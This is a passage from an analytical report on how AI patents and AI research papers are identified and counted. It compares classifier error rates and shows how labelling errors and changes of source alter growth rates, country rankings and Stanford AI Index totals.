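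In most components, few of the borderline documents were positive examples. Planning and control had 287, but machine learning had only 31 and speech 19. To stop the 15,000 anti-seeds from outweighing these examples, Pairolero and colleagues gave each of the 31 in machine learning about 480 times the weight of an anti-seed. This is a reasonable way to make a model learn from difficult cases, but a single wrong label among the 31 can badly skew the model.

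The new version labels about 50% more documents as AI each year than the old one. For documents published up to 2020, at least one version labels 2.63 million as AI, and they disagree about 1.45 million of these, or 55%. Within machine learning they disagree about 70%. (The overall figure is lower because both versions may call a document AI while assigning it to different components.)

In machine learning, fewer than one in 300 of these disputes concerned a borderline document, such as one scored 0.45 by one model and 0.55 by the other. In 42% of the machine learning disputes, one model gave a score of at least 0.9 and the other a score of 0.1 or less. For speech the share was 48%. One of the two models must have been wrong in each of these cases, so a score of 0.95 should not be read as a 95% chance that the patent is about AI.

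Pairolero and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two versions by reviewing a sample of their disagreements in a batch of 1,000 documents from 2019. The new version had a precision of 68% and a recall of 79%, against 50% and 21% for the old one. These figures, which appear in the paper's abstract, rest on 30 documents. The new version labelled 22 of them as AI, 15 correctly, and missed 4 others that were AI. The 95% interval for precision (15 out of 22) runs from 47% to 84%, and for recall (15 out of 19) from 57% to 91%.

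The two versions disagreed on all 30 documents, and the new version was right on 19 and the old one on 11. Two equally good classifiers would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The separate reviews of individual components strengthen the evidence for the new version somewhat. With those included, it was right in 135 of 229 judgements (59%), although in only 10 of 30 on AI hardware. The new version is probably an improvement, but a modest one on the documents where the two differ.

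The 68% and 79% also do not describe the dataset as a whole. They leave out every document on which the two versions agreed, and they come from 2019, right after the year that supplied most of the borderline training examples. Pairolero and colleagues say that any improvement should be treated as an upper bound. They could not repeat the original test on the 368 random documents because they had used the examiners' labels to train the new models. The 2023 version therefore has no precision or recall figure for a random sample of US patents, which is the information that users of its yearly totals would most want.

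The dataset includes the raw scores, so users can set their own threshold. Pairolero and colleagues suggest about 86% for a more accurate total. They chose this figure by matching the new version's totals to the old version's totals at a 35% threshold, where the old version's precision and recall were equal in the original test. The suggestion therefore depends on the same 368 documents, 40 of them AI. Even where raising the threshold reproduces the old total, it does not reproduce the old selection of patents.

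### Why 97% and 40% are not comparable

In April 2026, Fang and colleagues released a classifier with much higher published scores than the AIPD's. They took PatentSBERTa, another language model trained on patents, and trained it further on the AIPD's seeds and anti-seeds, keeping a fifth of the examples for testing. They report a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 91.3%, compared with 40.5% and 37.5% for the original AIPD, and cite the difference as evidence of a large improvement.

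The two pairs of figures come from very different tests. Fang and colleagues tested their classifier on 492 seeds and 1,973 anti-seeds. The seeds were patents that several classification schemes placed firmly within AI, and the anti-seeds were patents that the expansion method chose as unrelated to AI by citation, family and classification code. The classifier labelled 463 of them as AI, of which 449 were seeds. The AIPD's 40.5% comes from the documents left after seeds and anti-seeds are removed.

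In Toole and colleagues' figures, 64% of the documents that the original models labelled as AI lie in the two rings around the seeds. The seed and anti-seed sets almost entirely exclude these rings, so a test on seeds and anti-seeds provides very little evidence of how well the models classify the documents in them.

The original AIPD models would also have scored well on such a test. Toole and colleagues report how the models labelled their own training examples. Together, the eight models recognised 7,710 of 8,462 seeds and wrongly labelled 978 of 120,000 anti-seeds as AI. With four anti-seeds to each seed, the mix that Fang and colleagues used, this gives a precision of 96.5% and a recall of 91.1%, almost the same as the new classifier's scores. The comparison favours the old models, which had trained on these examples, whereas Fang and colleagues tested theirs on examples it had not seen.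 On random patents, which are harder to classify than seeds and anti-seeds, the old models had a precision of only 40.5% and a recall of 37.5%.

The main problem with the test is that it contains hardly any difficult patents. The proportion of AI patents matters less. It was 20% in Fang and colleagues' test and 11% in the USPTO's random sample. If the new classifier kept its error rates on a sample with 11% AI patents, its precision would fall from 97% to about 94%.

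Erana and Finlayson (2024), two of the researchers behind the borderline examples in the AIPD rebuild, measured this effect directly in *Automated Neural Patent Landscaping in the Small Data Regime*. They trained several designs of classifier on the same 1,580 documents, half of them easy (seeds and anti-seeds) and half borderline, and scored each half separately. A classifier with the original AIPD's design had an F1 score of 0.82 on the easy documents and 0.62 on the borderline ones. Another earlier design scored 0.92 and 0.63. The best of their own designs scored 0.69 on the borderline documents. Abood and Feltenberger had reported F1 scores above 0.95 for their method on seeds and anti-seeds. Erana and Finlayson conclude that testing on such data alone "gives a misleading view of model performance".

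The USPTO chose the seeds with database queries and drew the anti-seeds at random, although Fang and colleagues describe both as manually labelled. When examiners checked 216 of each, they rejected 17 of the seeds and found that 16 of the anti-seeds were about AI. A score of 97% means the classifier reproduces these labels very well, including some that examiners would call wrong.

Fang and colleagues also compared the patents that only their classifier labelled as AI with those that only the AIPD did, using the patents on which both agreed as a benchmark. Their citation measure divides the share of a group's outside citations that go to the benchmark by the share expected if citations were random. They average this ratio across both directions of citation, and a value above 1 means the two groups cite each other more than chance would predict.

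In all seven components tested, the patents found only by the new classifier had stronger citation links to the benchmark than those found only by the AIPD. In most components they also had weaker links to patents that both systems rejected. When Fang and colleagues compared vocabulary, giving less weight to words common in non-AI patents, the new classifier's patents were closer to the benchmark in every component except natural language processing.

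This is good evidence that, where the two systems disagree, the patents the new classifier selects are on average closer to the core of AI. It does not give an error rate, since a group can resemble the benchmark on average while containing many false positives. The method also favours a classifier that selects only typical AI patents. For example, a patent that applies a neural network to crop spraying may be an AI patent and still cite mostly agricultural machinery.

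Fang and colleagues used the same two checks to justify applying the classifier to China, working from English versions of Chinese abstracts and claims. Chinese patents labelled AI were much more closely linked to American AI patents than other Chinese patents were, so the classifier clearly picks up something real in the Chinese data. But the checks don't show whether it makes errors at the same rate in both countries, and a comparison of national totals depends on that. Measuring the error rates would take a random sample of patents from each country, labelled by people who apply the same definition.

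A Chinese project shows that a classifier's score can depend on who labels the test patents. In *DeepInnovation AI*, Gong, Zou and colleagues (2025) built a worldwide dataset of 2.36 million AI patents from 1960 to 2020. They first sorted patents by keyword and IPC code, then asked GPT-4 whether each title and abstract was related to AI. They used its answers to help train two further classifiers. The final classifier had a precision of 0.963 on 100,000 test patents labelled in the same way, but 0.807 on 6,000 patents labelled by people. This means that about 4% of the patents it classified as AI were wrong in the first test, and about 19% in the second. Recall was slightly higher in the second test, at 0.992 compared with 0.974.

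| Classifier | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AIPD | Its own seeds and anti-seeds, mixed one to four | 96.5% | 91.1% |
| Original AIPD | 368 random documents from outside those sets | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Fang and colleagues | Held-out seeds and anti-seeds | 97.0% | 91.3% |
| Gong and colleagues | Patents labelled with the help of GPT-4 | 96.3% | 97.4% |
| Gong and colleagues | Patents labelled by people | 80.7% | 99.2% |

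Even the 0.807 is hard to apply to the finished dataset. In the set labelled by people, the classifier wrongly accepted 16% of the patents that were not about AI. It cannot have had that error rate across the whole collection of nearly 100 million patents, because only about 2.4% of them are in the dataset. Probably the human-labelled set had unusually many difficult cases, or the first round of sorting had already removed most of the easy ones. The set also contained far more AI patents than a random sample would, since the published error rates imply a share of over 40%.

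Another approach is to improve the training labels. The University of Maryland paper *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents* proposes using CPC codes to refine them, borrowing from positive-unlabelled learning. This technique treats only the positive examples as known and everything else as undecided, instead of assuming that everything else is negative. The idea suits patents well, because examiners found that about 7% of the AIPD's anti-seeds were AI. A classifier trained this way would still need to be tested on random patents.

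### Do people agree on what an AI patent is?

All these tests treat somebody's judgement as the truth, but those judgements can differ widely for borderline patents. In a second review, Pairolero and colleagues randomly sampled 300 documents that the new AIPD labels as AI and the old one does not. Three reviewers took 100 each. One accepted 59 as AI and another only 20, and the overall rate was 39%. The share of AI patents in random batches of 100 would rarely differ by more than about 15 points, so nearly all of that gap must come from the reviewers.

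There are about 1.1 million such documents up to 2020. About 220,000 of them are AI patents by the strictest reviewer's standard, and about 660,000 are by the most generous reviewer's.

The examiners in the original test had a similar problem, since they often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The counts that Toole and colleagues published for the 368 random documents give a kappa of about 0.28, which is poor. The students who labelled borderline patents for Erana and Finlayson reached 0.81, which is very good, even though those patents were chosen for being difficult.

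So people can agree on whether a patent involves AI, at least under some conditions. The students all worked in the same laboratory, had at least two years' experience of AI research, and answered only that question. The examiners had to consider eight components, some of them very broad. Toole and colleagues note that in planning and control and in knowledge processing, cases where the examiners disagreed far outnumbered those where both said AI. These two components contribute the most documents to the AIPD's total. The students' agreement also shows only that they shared a standard, and a different laboratory might agree just as well on another one.

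According to Pairolero and colleagues, the disputes arise partly because many US patents describe a device that receives data, processes it with programmed logic and acts on the result. Both a thermostat and a self-driving car fit that description, and the definition of planning and control gives little help in deciding where between them AI begins. Hardware is similarly hard to classify because a faster chip speeds up all computing, including AI.

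The example patents that Fang and colleagues give for each component show how broad the definition is. Their example for planning and control is a fuzzy-logic controller that adjusts the cooling of a computer processor. For natural language processing, they chose a system that breaks a web page into pieces and queues them for translation. Many AI researchers would not count either one as an AI patent.

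A patent can also use AI without contributing anything to it. The AIPD counts an invention if its abstract or claims describe the use of at least one AI component, whether or not that component is what's new about the invention. This suits someone studying how widely AI has spread through other technologies. Someone measuring progress in AI itself would probably leave out a patent that adds a standard neural network to a milking machine, and neither choice would be a labelling error.

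More training data will not settle such questions. If reviewers make careless mistakes in both directions, a classifier trained on enough of their labels can average the mistakes out and may be more consistent than any of them. But if one reviewer thinks fuzzy logic is AI and another does not, averaging their labels only produces a compromise that neither would defend. Gong and colleagues used a language model to do the labelling, so the same instructions were applied to every patent, but this makes the definition harder to inspect. Pairolero and colleagues warn that it can be hard to find out why a generative model made a particular decision, or to make sure that it applies the same definition later.

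The AIPD reports each component separately, so users can fairly easily choose the definition that fits their question. The choice makes a large difference. Across all eight components, yearly US AI applications rose by 33% between 2018 and 2023, from almost 76,000 to just over 101,000. In machine learning alone, they rose by 142%, from nearly 12,000 to almost 29,000.

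## How labelling errors change totals, trends and rankings

Forecasters usually care less about the total number of AI patents than about how fast it is growing and who has the most. A badly wrong total can still give the right growth rate or ranking, depending on how the errors vary over time and between patent holders.

### From wrong labels to wrong growth rates

Let N be the true number of AI patents in a year and M the number that a method labels as AI. As explained earlier,

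M = N × recall ÷ precision

Pairolero and colleagues use the same equation for the AIPD. Dividing a later year (2) by an earlier one (1) turns it into a formula for growth:

M₂ ÷ M₁ = (N₂ ÷ N₁) × (recall₂ ÷ recall₁) × (precision₁ ÷ precision₂)

If recall and precision stay the same, the last two terms equal 1 and the measured growth is correct, even if the method is poor. For example, with 40% recall and 50% precision, a true rise from 10,000 to 20,000 patents is measured as a rise from 8,000 to 16,000, which understates both totals but correctly shows that the number doubled.

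Precision is unlikely to stay the same while AI patents are becoming more common, even if the classifier doesn't change at all. A classifier that keeps making the same kinds of mistake has a constant false-positive rate, which is the share of non-AI patents that it wrongly labels as AI. Suppose this rate is 2% and recall is 80%, and compare two years:

| | Earlier year | Later year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
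| All patents | 300,000 | 400,000 | 1.33 times |
| True AI patents | 9,000 | 24,000 | 2.67 times |
| AI patents found (80%) | 7,200 | 19,200 | 2.67 times |
| False positives (2% of the rest) | 5,820 | 7,520 | 1.29 times |
| Measured AI patents | 13,020 | 26,720 | 2.05 times |
| Precision | 55% | 72% | |

The true number of AI patents grew by 167%, but the measured number grew by only 105%. False positives made up nearly half of the measured count in the earlier year, and they grew slowly because the number of non-AI patents grew slowly. A constant false-positive rate therefore makes growth look slower than it is whenever AI patents are growing faster than other patents.

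If the error rates are known, it is possible to work backwards. With T for the total number of patents and f for the false-positive rate,

N = (M − f × T) ÷ (recall − f)

which recovers the 9,000 and the 24,000 exactly. But the result depends heavily on f. An analyst who thought the rate was 1% would calculate growth of 2.27 times, and one who thought it was 3% would get 3.66 times.

Real tests measure the false-positive rate much less precisely than that. In the USPTO's test of the original AIPD, the models wrongly labelled 22 of 328 non-AI documents as AI, or 6.7%, with a 95% interval from 4.5% to 9.9%. The AIPD labels 10.8% of all documents as AI. Applying the formula with that interval and the measured recall of 37.5% gives a true AI share between about 3% and 19%. To measure a false-positive rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, someone would have to check about 3,000 non-AI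 patents by hand.

Errors can also make the number of AI patents appear to grow when it is constant. Suppose inventors file 10,000 AI patents every year, and a classifier with a precision of 80% finds 40% of them in the first year and 80% a few years later. The count rises from 5,000 to 10,000. The share it finds could rise if applicants gradually adopted the vocabulary that the classifier had learned to look for, or if most of the training examples were recent, so that the classifier recognised new AI patents better than old ones.

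To detect a change in error rates over time, researchers would need to label a random sample from each period and compare them. The 368 documents in the USPTO's test, spread over more than four decades, are far too few for this.

### One dataset at three thresholds

Raising the classification threshold in the 2023 version of the AIPD from 50% to 93% removes about a third of the documents counted as AI, even though the patents and the classifier stay the same. The dataset includes labels at three thresholds: the standard 50%, the 86% that Pairolero and colleagues suggest for a more accurate total, and 93%, which gives roughly the same total as the original version.

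The argument against the 50% threshold is that recall was higher than precision in both the training statistics and the manual review. If the same holds for US patents in general, the total is too high.

The 86% threshold is a compromise between two periods. To match the original version's totals at a 35% threshold, the new version needs a threshold of 81% for 2000 to 2014 but 90% from 2017 on. The new version therefore shows faster growth between the two periods than the original at any fixed threshold from 81% to 90%. From 2015 to 2018, the original count is roughly flat, while the new one rises slightly.

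The counts alone are not enough to tell which version's trend is more accurate. The trends may differ because only the original models used citations. Recent patents had had little time to be cited by later ones, which could have lowered those models' recall for the last few years. But the new version may be biased towards recent patents, because most of its borderline training examples date from 2018, so its faster growth may come partly from overcounting them.

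### Four methods on the same patents

Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, compared four ways of finding AI patents among all US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. Three are versions of methods described earlier: Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's keyword search, WIPO's 2019 combination of codes and keywords, and the original AIPD classifier. The fourth, which they call the science method, selects patents that cite research papers on AI.

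| Method | AI patents, 1990–2019 | Growth, 2000–09 | Growth, 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 54,145 | 39% | 377% |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 121% | 302% |
| Science | 178,004 | 132% | 91% |
| USPTO (AIPD) | 595,047 | 116% | 107% |

The largest set of patents classified as AI is 11 times the size of the smallest. In the 1990s, AI made up 1% to 2% of US patents by any of the classification methods, but by 2019 the share was about 3% by one method and 17% by another.

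Together the four methods labelled about 732,000 patents as AI, but only 10,062 of them, or 1.37%, received the label from all four. This figure somewhat overstates the disagreement because the keyword set is so small. Even if the other three methods had labelled every patent in it as AI, the overlap would have been only 7.4%. About 19% of the keyword patents received the label from all three other methods, which is a fairer measure but still low for a set that should consist of fairly obvious cases.

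Hötte and colleagues also compared the methods in pairs using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It was around 20% or lower for every pair throughout the period. Again, differences in set size limited the score. The keyword and USPTO sets could not have scored above 9% over the whole period even if one had contained the other.

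The trends matter more to a forecaster. Growth sped up sharply in the 2010s according to the keyword and WIPO methods but slowed according to the other two. The slowdown in the USPTO set was slight, from 116% to 107%. A forecaster extending each trend by a decade in 2019 would have expected AI patents to double by 2029 using the USPTO set, but to increase nearly fivefold using the keyword set.

Over the whole three decades, average yearly growth was similar for all four methods, at between 12% and 15%. Hötte and colleagues found that only the USPTO set grew significantly more slowly than the others, and they caution that the tests rely on very few observations. All four methods therefore show large and fairly similar growth in AI patenting since 1990, but their results differ on whether it was accelerating at the end of the period, which matters most for a forecast.

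Some of this reflects different definitions of AI rather than error. The USPTO classifier covers knowledge processing and planning, which include a great deal of ordinary software, while the keyword search picks up mainly machine learning and robotics. Hötte and colleagues found that four of the over forty terms on the original list ("machine learning", "neural network", "robot" and "pattern recognition") were enough to find most of the patents in the keyword set. If machine learning grew rapidly in the 2010s while older kinds of AI did not, both trends could be accurate for the kind of AI they cover. But a search that depends on a few fashionable terms will also show growth when applicants merely start using those terms more. Hötte and colleagues accept that the strong results for the keyword and WIPO sets may partly reflect the popularity of buzzwords.

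The study mainly tested whether AI is a general purpose technology, one that, like electricity, keeps improving and leads to further inventions in many other fields. The methods agreed better on this question. All four sets of patents grew, drew citations from a wide range of fields, and overlapped with many other technologies, although the spread of citations was widest in the small keyword set and narrowest in the large USPTO set. A qualitative conclusion like this can hold even when methods disagree about many individual patents.

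Other conclusions depend on the classification method. Among patents from 2010 to 2017, 52% of the science set had some public research support, compared with 22% of the USPTO set. Depending on which set it used, a government could conclude that AI invention relies heavily on public money or that it is mostly privately funded. Hötte and colleagues recommend choosing the method to suit the question, with the USPTO set for studying the spread of AI through other technologies and the science set for studying the role of academic research. For policy decisions, they advise using more than one method.

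### When errors change a ranking

The top of the company ranking in Hötte and colleagues' study hardly depends on the method. IBM comes first and Microsoft second in all four sets, and Google is always in the top five. Lower down, the differences between companies are small and the order changes with the method. Apple is fourth in the science set but outside the top ten in the other three, while Samsung is in the top five in those three but outside the top ten in the science set. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, is fourth in the keyword set and appears in no other top ten, presumably because the keyword search includes so much robotics.

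These differences combine errors with differences in definition. In *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification*, Emer, Lippi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of errors by testing classifiers against existing labels. The classifiers assigned CPC subclasses, which are four-character codes such as G06N, to 10,000 US patents from 2019. Emer and colleagues then used the predicted codes to count patents in each subclass and to rank countries and patent owners, and compared the results with those from the official codes. They did not specifically test AI labels, so their figures indicate what can happen to a ranking but do not give an error rate for AI patents.

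They compared three systems. The first was an encoder, a version of BERT for Patents they had trained to cope with rare subclasses. The second was Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model they had trained further for this task. The third was a hybrid that used the encoder for most patents and passed the 5% it was least certain about to the language model.

| | Encoder | Language model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
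| F1 score | 0.616 | 0.602 | 0.614 |
| Error in counts | 22.0% | 28.5% | 21.1% |
| Average shift in country rank | 1.43 places | 1.34 places | 1.46 places |
| Average shift in owner rank | 2.91 places | 2.87 places | 3.00 places |

The error in counts is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and official counts, divided by the total number of official codes. The language model did worst on this measure and on the F1 score, but its rankings of countries and owners were slightly closer to the official ones.

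For ranking countries, it matters more that a classifier's error rate is the same for each country than that it is low. Suppose country A has 1,000 patents in a field and country B has 900. A poor classifier that finds half of each country's patents counts 500 and 450, which preserves the order. A much better one that finds 80% of A's patents and 95% of B's counts 800 and 855, which wrongly puts B first. The language model's errors may have been spread slightly more evenly, but Emer and colleagues did not establish this, and the differences between the systems are small enough that chance could explain them.

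All three systems did much worse on Section Y of the CPC, which covers subjects that cut across other fields, such as technologies to counter climate change. The error in counts rose to between 53% and 72%, and owners moved by about five places in the rankings on average. Emer and colleagues found that subclasses with more varied contents were harder to classify, even after accounting for the number of training examples in each. AI also cuts across many fields, so the errors in Section Y may be a better guide to errors in AI labels than the overall average.

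On the other hand, the test probably exaggerates the danger for worldwide totals. With 10,000 patents spread over hundreds of subclasses, many rankings must depend on a handful of patents, and a single mistake can move a country several places. National AI totals are much larger and further apart. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition shows about 98,000 AI patents granted in 2024 for China and 15,900 for the United States. For classification errors alone to have put China ahead, the ratio of recall to precision would have to be more than six times as high for Chinese patents as for American ones. Differences in language and drafting style could make the error rates unequal, but hardly by that much.

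### The AI Index and its changing totals

Factors other than labelling errors can also change a ranking. Stanford's AI Index has reported that the United States received far more AI patents than China in one year, and that China received far more in an adjacent year.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report* has changed how it counts patents several times. The 2022 edition counted patent families, which CSET and the firm 1790 Analytics had selected by code and keyword. The 2023 edition had no patent section in its research chapter. The 2024 edition kept CSET as its source but led with granted patents. The 2025 edition replaced CSET with PATSTAT Global, the European Patent Office's worldwide database, which the 2026 edition also uses.

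| Edition | Headline total | What it counts | Source | Implied grants in the year before | China's share of grants | US share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 141,240 for 2021 | Families filed | CSET and 1790 Analytics | | 5.9% | 39.6% |
| 2023 | None | | | | | |
| 2024 | 62,264 for 2022 | Grants | CSET | About 38,300 | 61.1% | 20.9% |
| 2025 | 122,511 for 2023 | Grants | PATSTAT Global | About 94,500 | 69.7% | 14.2% |
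| 2026 | 131,121 for 2024 | Grants | PATSTAT Global | About 121,200 | 74.2% | 12.1% |

Within each edition, AI patents grew by 62.7% in 2022, 29.6% in 2023 and 8.2% in 2024. Combining the headline totals from different editions instead shows a 56% fall in 2022, a near doubling in 2023 and a 7% rise in 2024. The apparent fall comes from switching from filings to grants. Most of the apparent doubling comes from the switch to PATSTAT, because the 2025 edition's growth rate implies about 94,500 grants for 2022, about 50% more than the 62,264 in the previous edition.

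The switch also changed the long-run trend. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a summary of the 2024 edition, reports that AI patent grants increased more than 31 times between 2010 and 2022, which implies at most about 2,000 grants in 2010. The 2025 edition has 3,833 for that year, which makes its increase up to 2022 about 25 times. In the older series, the United States had 54.1% of all AI patent grants in 2010, whereas its share in the newer series peaked at 42.8% in 2015.

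Revisions between the 2025 and 2026 editions, which share a source, are small. The figure for 2010 went from 3,833 to 3,866, and the implied figure for 2023 is about 1% lower than the original. A forecaster can therefore avoid most of the trouble caused by revisions by taking every year from a single edition, though this does not correct drift in the labels themselves.

The reversal between China and the United States happened while CSET was still the source. The 2022 edition lists 87,343 Chinese AI applications for 2021 but only 1,407 grants. The chart in the 2024 edition shows about 35,300 Chinese grants for 2022, which would be a 25-fold increase in one year. Most likely, the earlier data were missing most Chinese grants. A poor AI label can't explain the jump, because the search evidently found Chinese applications. A reader of the 2022 edition could easily have concluded that China was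 filing many AI patents that its own patent office would not grant.

CSET's way of recording grants may also mislead. According to Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence patent applications*, which republishes CSET's figures, each patent family counts once, and counts as granted if any patent in it has been granted. A family still awaiting decisions therefore counts as "not granted", but will change category if one of its applications succeeds. In the 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index, the share of AI patents not granted rises from 42.2% in 2015 to 67.4% in 2022. Part of this rise, which Stanford HAI presents as a marked shift in approvals, is probably because examiners had not yet reached the newer applications.

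Some figures do not match even within an edition. In the 2022 edition, the numbers and percentages for individual countries imply a world total of about 172,000, not the stated 141,240. This may be because a patent family with filings in several countries counts once in each. The text of the 2026 edition gives the United States 15,290 grants, while its chart shows 15,920. The chart is almost certainly right, since only 15,920 fits the stated share of 12.1%. The number in the text probably has two digits swapped.

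### Rival world totals

The most recent totals come from two different producers. Stanford HAI counts 131,121 AI grants for 2024, and IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) reports 107,279 for 2025. Put side by side, they suggest a fall of 18%, but neither producer found a fall in its own worldwide series. IFI CLAIMS reports a rise of 83% over three years, which implies about 58,600 grants in 2022. For that one year there are thus three different totals:

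- about 58,600, from IFI CLAIMS
- 62,264, from the 2024 edition of the AI Index
- about 94,500, from the 2025 edition.

The two producers are much closer on growth. The IFI CLAIMS series grew by about 22% a year from 2022 to 2025, and the newer Stanford series by about 18% a year from 2022 to 2024. The growth formula predicts roughly this if each method's errors are fairly stable. The periods differ, though, and Stanford's average doesn't show that its growth slowed to 8.2% in 2024. IFI CLAIMS also finds that US AI grants were about 7% lower in 2025 than in 2023, so whether AI patenting is still growing depends on the country as well as the method.

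Even producers who use the same label may count different things. NCSES's *Worldwide utility patents in AI granted to inventors*, a series from the US government's centre for science statistics, uses CSET's codes and keywords but counts only the first patent granted in each family. It assigns that patent to the country where the inventors are, so a Chinese company's patent on work done at its laboratory in California would count as American.

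The largest gap is between CSET's search and the AIPD. Pairolero and colleagues compare the two for 2020. CSET found just over 10,000 AI patents and around 65,000 applications worldwide, while the original AIPD, at its 35% threshold, had nearly 150,000 documents from the US patent office alone. They take this as a sign that CSET's search misses many AI patents, as searches by code and keyword tend to do. It probably does, but the comparison overstates how many. The AIPD counts an application and the resulting patent as two documents, whereas CSET groups them into one family. CSET's figures also come from a report published in 2020, which may not have covered the full year. And the AIPD's definition of AI is so broad that a more careful search would be designed to exclude many of its documents.

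## Counts of AI papers: labels, coverage and changes in publishing

Patent offices sort every patent under a shared scheme of codes, but research papers have no equivalent. Anyone who counts AI papers has to pick a database and decide which of its papers are about AI. Stanford's AI Index has changed both choices several times, and its totals for 2021 range from about 240,000 to 496,000.

### How papers get the label

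The simplest label is the subject category that authors choose when they submit a paper to arXiv, the main repository for computer science preprints. One category is called artificial intelligence, but machine learning, language, vision and robotics have their own, so counting only the AI category gives a total that is far too low. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2024) add in *DeepDiveAI* that AI often appears in papers from other fields, whose authors may not choose an AI category. Author-chosen labels have no published error rate, because the author's choice defines which category a paper belongs to.

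For a 2018 report on AI research, the scientific publisher Elsevier searched its database of papers for several hundred keywords taken from teaching materials, research, patents and news. This method has the same weaknesses as keyword searches for patents, including the need to update the list of keywords.

CSET combined the two ideas. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) trained a classifier to predict whether a paper's authors would have put it in one of seven AI-related arXiv categories. CSET could then apply it to papers that had never been on arXiv. The classifier had a precision of 83% and a recall of 85%, so its errors would nearly cancel out in a total, leaving it about 2% too high. But the test used categories chosen by arXiv authors, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier performs on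 papers from other sources, such as crop science journals.

The AI Index has used a different method since 2025. It starts with OpenAlex, a free database of over 260 million publications, and keeps only those that OpenAlex assigns to computer science. It then applies the CSO Classifier, which is built on the Computer Science Ontology, a hierarchy of about 15,000 research topics. Stanford HAI counts 2,369 of these topics as AI. The classifier reads a paper's title and abstract in three steps:

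1. It looks for direct mentions of topics, such as "convolutional neural network".
2. It uses word embeddings to find related topics that the text does not name.
3. It removes topics that do not fit with the rest and adds the broader ones above those that remain, such as "machine learning".

Salatino and colleagues (2019) tested their classifier on 70 papers labelled by experts and found a precision and a recall of roughly 75% for individual topics. The error rate for the broader AI label could be lower, because an AI paper assigned the wrong AI topic is still correctly counted as AI. Stanford HAI extended the classifier and gives no precision or recall for its version.

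Zhou and colleagues tested their labels properly, and the scores depended heavily on the choice of test documents, as with patent classifiers. They trained a first classifier on 22,000 papers from three leading machine learning conferences and 22,000 from unrelated fields such as agriculture, nursing and dentistry. On held-out papers of the same two kinds, its precision was 98% and its recall 99%. On 1,963 computing papers that experts had labelled by hand, precision fell to 75% and recall to 82%. Its accuracy on those papers was 70%, only slightly above the 68% that a program would have achieved by labelling every paper as AI.

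Because this first pass was rough, Zhou and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-Plus, label a sample of the 9.48 million accepted papers, and used those labels to train a second classifier. The second classifier rejected more than half of the accepted papers, leaving 4.43 million AI papers from 1956 to 2023. On the expert-labelled papers, it had a recall of 99% and a precision of 77%. At those rates, a count of AI papers would be 29% too high.

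They describe this final classifier as good at avoiding false positives, but the 97% they cite is the share of its rejections that were correct. The classifier accepted 63% of the papers that the experts considered not to be about AI. The language model on its own did better, with a precision of 91% and a recall of 93%, but running it on millions of papers costs much more.

### A biology paper with a neural network

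Suppose biologists train a neural network to count dying cells in microscope images. They publish in a biology journal, and the abstract mentions the network once.

| Method | Would it count the paper? |
|---|---|
| arXiv categories | Only if the authors posted it there and chose an AI category |
| Elsevier's keywords | Probably |
| CSET's classifier | Hard to predict, as most of the abstract is about cells |
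| AI Index, main series | Only if OpenAlex assigns it to computer science |
| AI Index, science chapter | Yes, if the journal is in the database |
| Zhou and colleagues | Probably not |

Zhou and colleagues would probably miss it because their non-AI training examples included biology papers, so the first classifier may have learned to treat biology vocabulary as a sign that a paper isn't about AI. A paper that passed this stage would go to a second classifier, trained on a language model's judgements of whether each text belonged to the field of AI. Zhou and colleagues treated the language model's "ambiguous" answers as "no".

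The AI Index's main series would normally leave the paper out, but its chapter on science counts papers differently. For that chapter, Stanford HAI searched Web of Science, a commercial database, for seven terms, including "neural network", in ten groups of natural sciences. The search covers neuroscience, where the phrase can also mean a network of living neurons, so some of its hits may have nothing to do with AI.

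As with patents that merely use AI, leaving out the biology paper matters little for forecasting capability but a great deal for forecasting how widely scientists will use AI. The main AI Index series covers only computer science, so it is better suited to forecasting capability.

### What the AI Index series covers

In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI counts roughly 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. The count grew by an average of about 9% a year over that period, and by 6.3% in 2024. The series covers only papers in English, so it misses work that Chinese researchers publish in Chinese. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI acknowledged that limiting the search to computer science may leave out papers that use AI methods in other fields, such as the social sciences.

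AI made up 41.8% of computer science papers in 2023 and 40.9% in 2024. Combining these shares with the totals gives growth of about 8% for computer science as a whole in 2024, slightly faster than for AI. This is surprising given the attention to generative AI that year, and changes in what OpenAlex covers may explain it.

Papers labeled as generative AI rose from 13,070 in 2023 to 34,210 in 2024. Subtracting them from the totals leaves about 229,700 other AI papers in 2023 and 223,700 in 2024, a fall of nearly 3%. By this measure, generative AI accounted for all of the net growth in AI papers. Some of the growth in generative AI papers is probably a change of wording, as with patents on large language models.

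The published shares for each topic are easy to misread because the 2025 and 2026 editions appear to calculate them differently. The number of machine learning papers rose from 183,780 to 195,890 between the two editions, but the published share for machine learning fell from 75.7% to 37%. A paper can have several topics, and the 75.7% is a share of papers, whereas the 37% appears to be a share of all topic labels. As a share of papers, the 2026 figure would be 76%.

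Missing institutions are a more serious problem for country shares. OpenAlex takes countries from the authors' institutions, and when the institution is missing, Stanford HAI lists the country as unknown. The share of papers listed as unknown rose from 20.7% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the database's records. As a result, the shares of all the main countries fell.

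| | Share of all, 2023 | Share of all, 2024 | Share of known, 2023 | Share of known, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 15.2% | 11.1% | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| India | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 12.0% |

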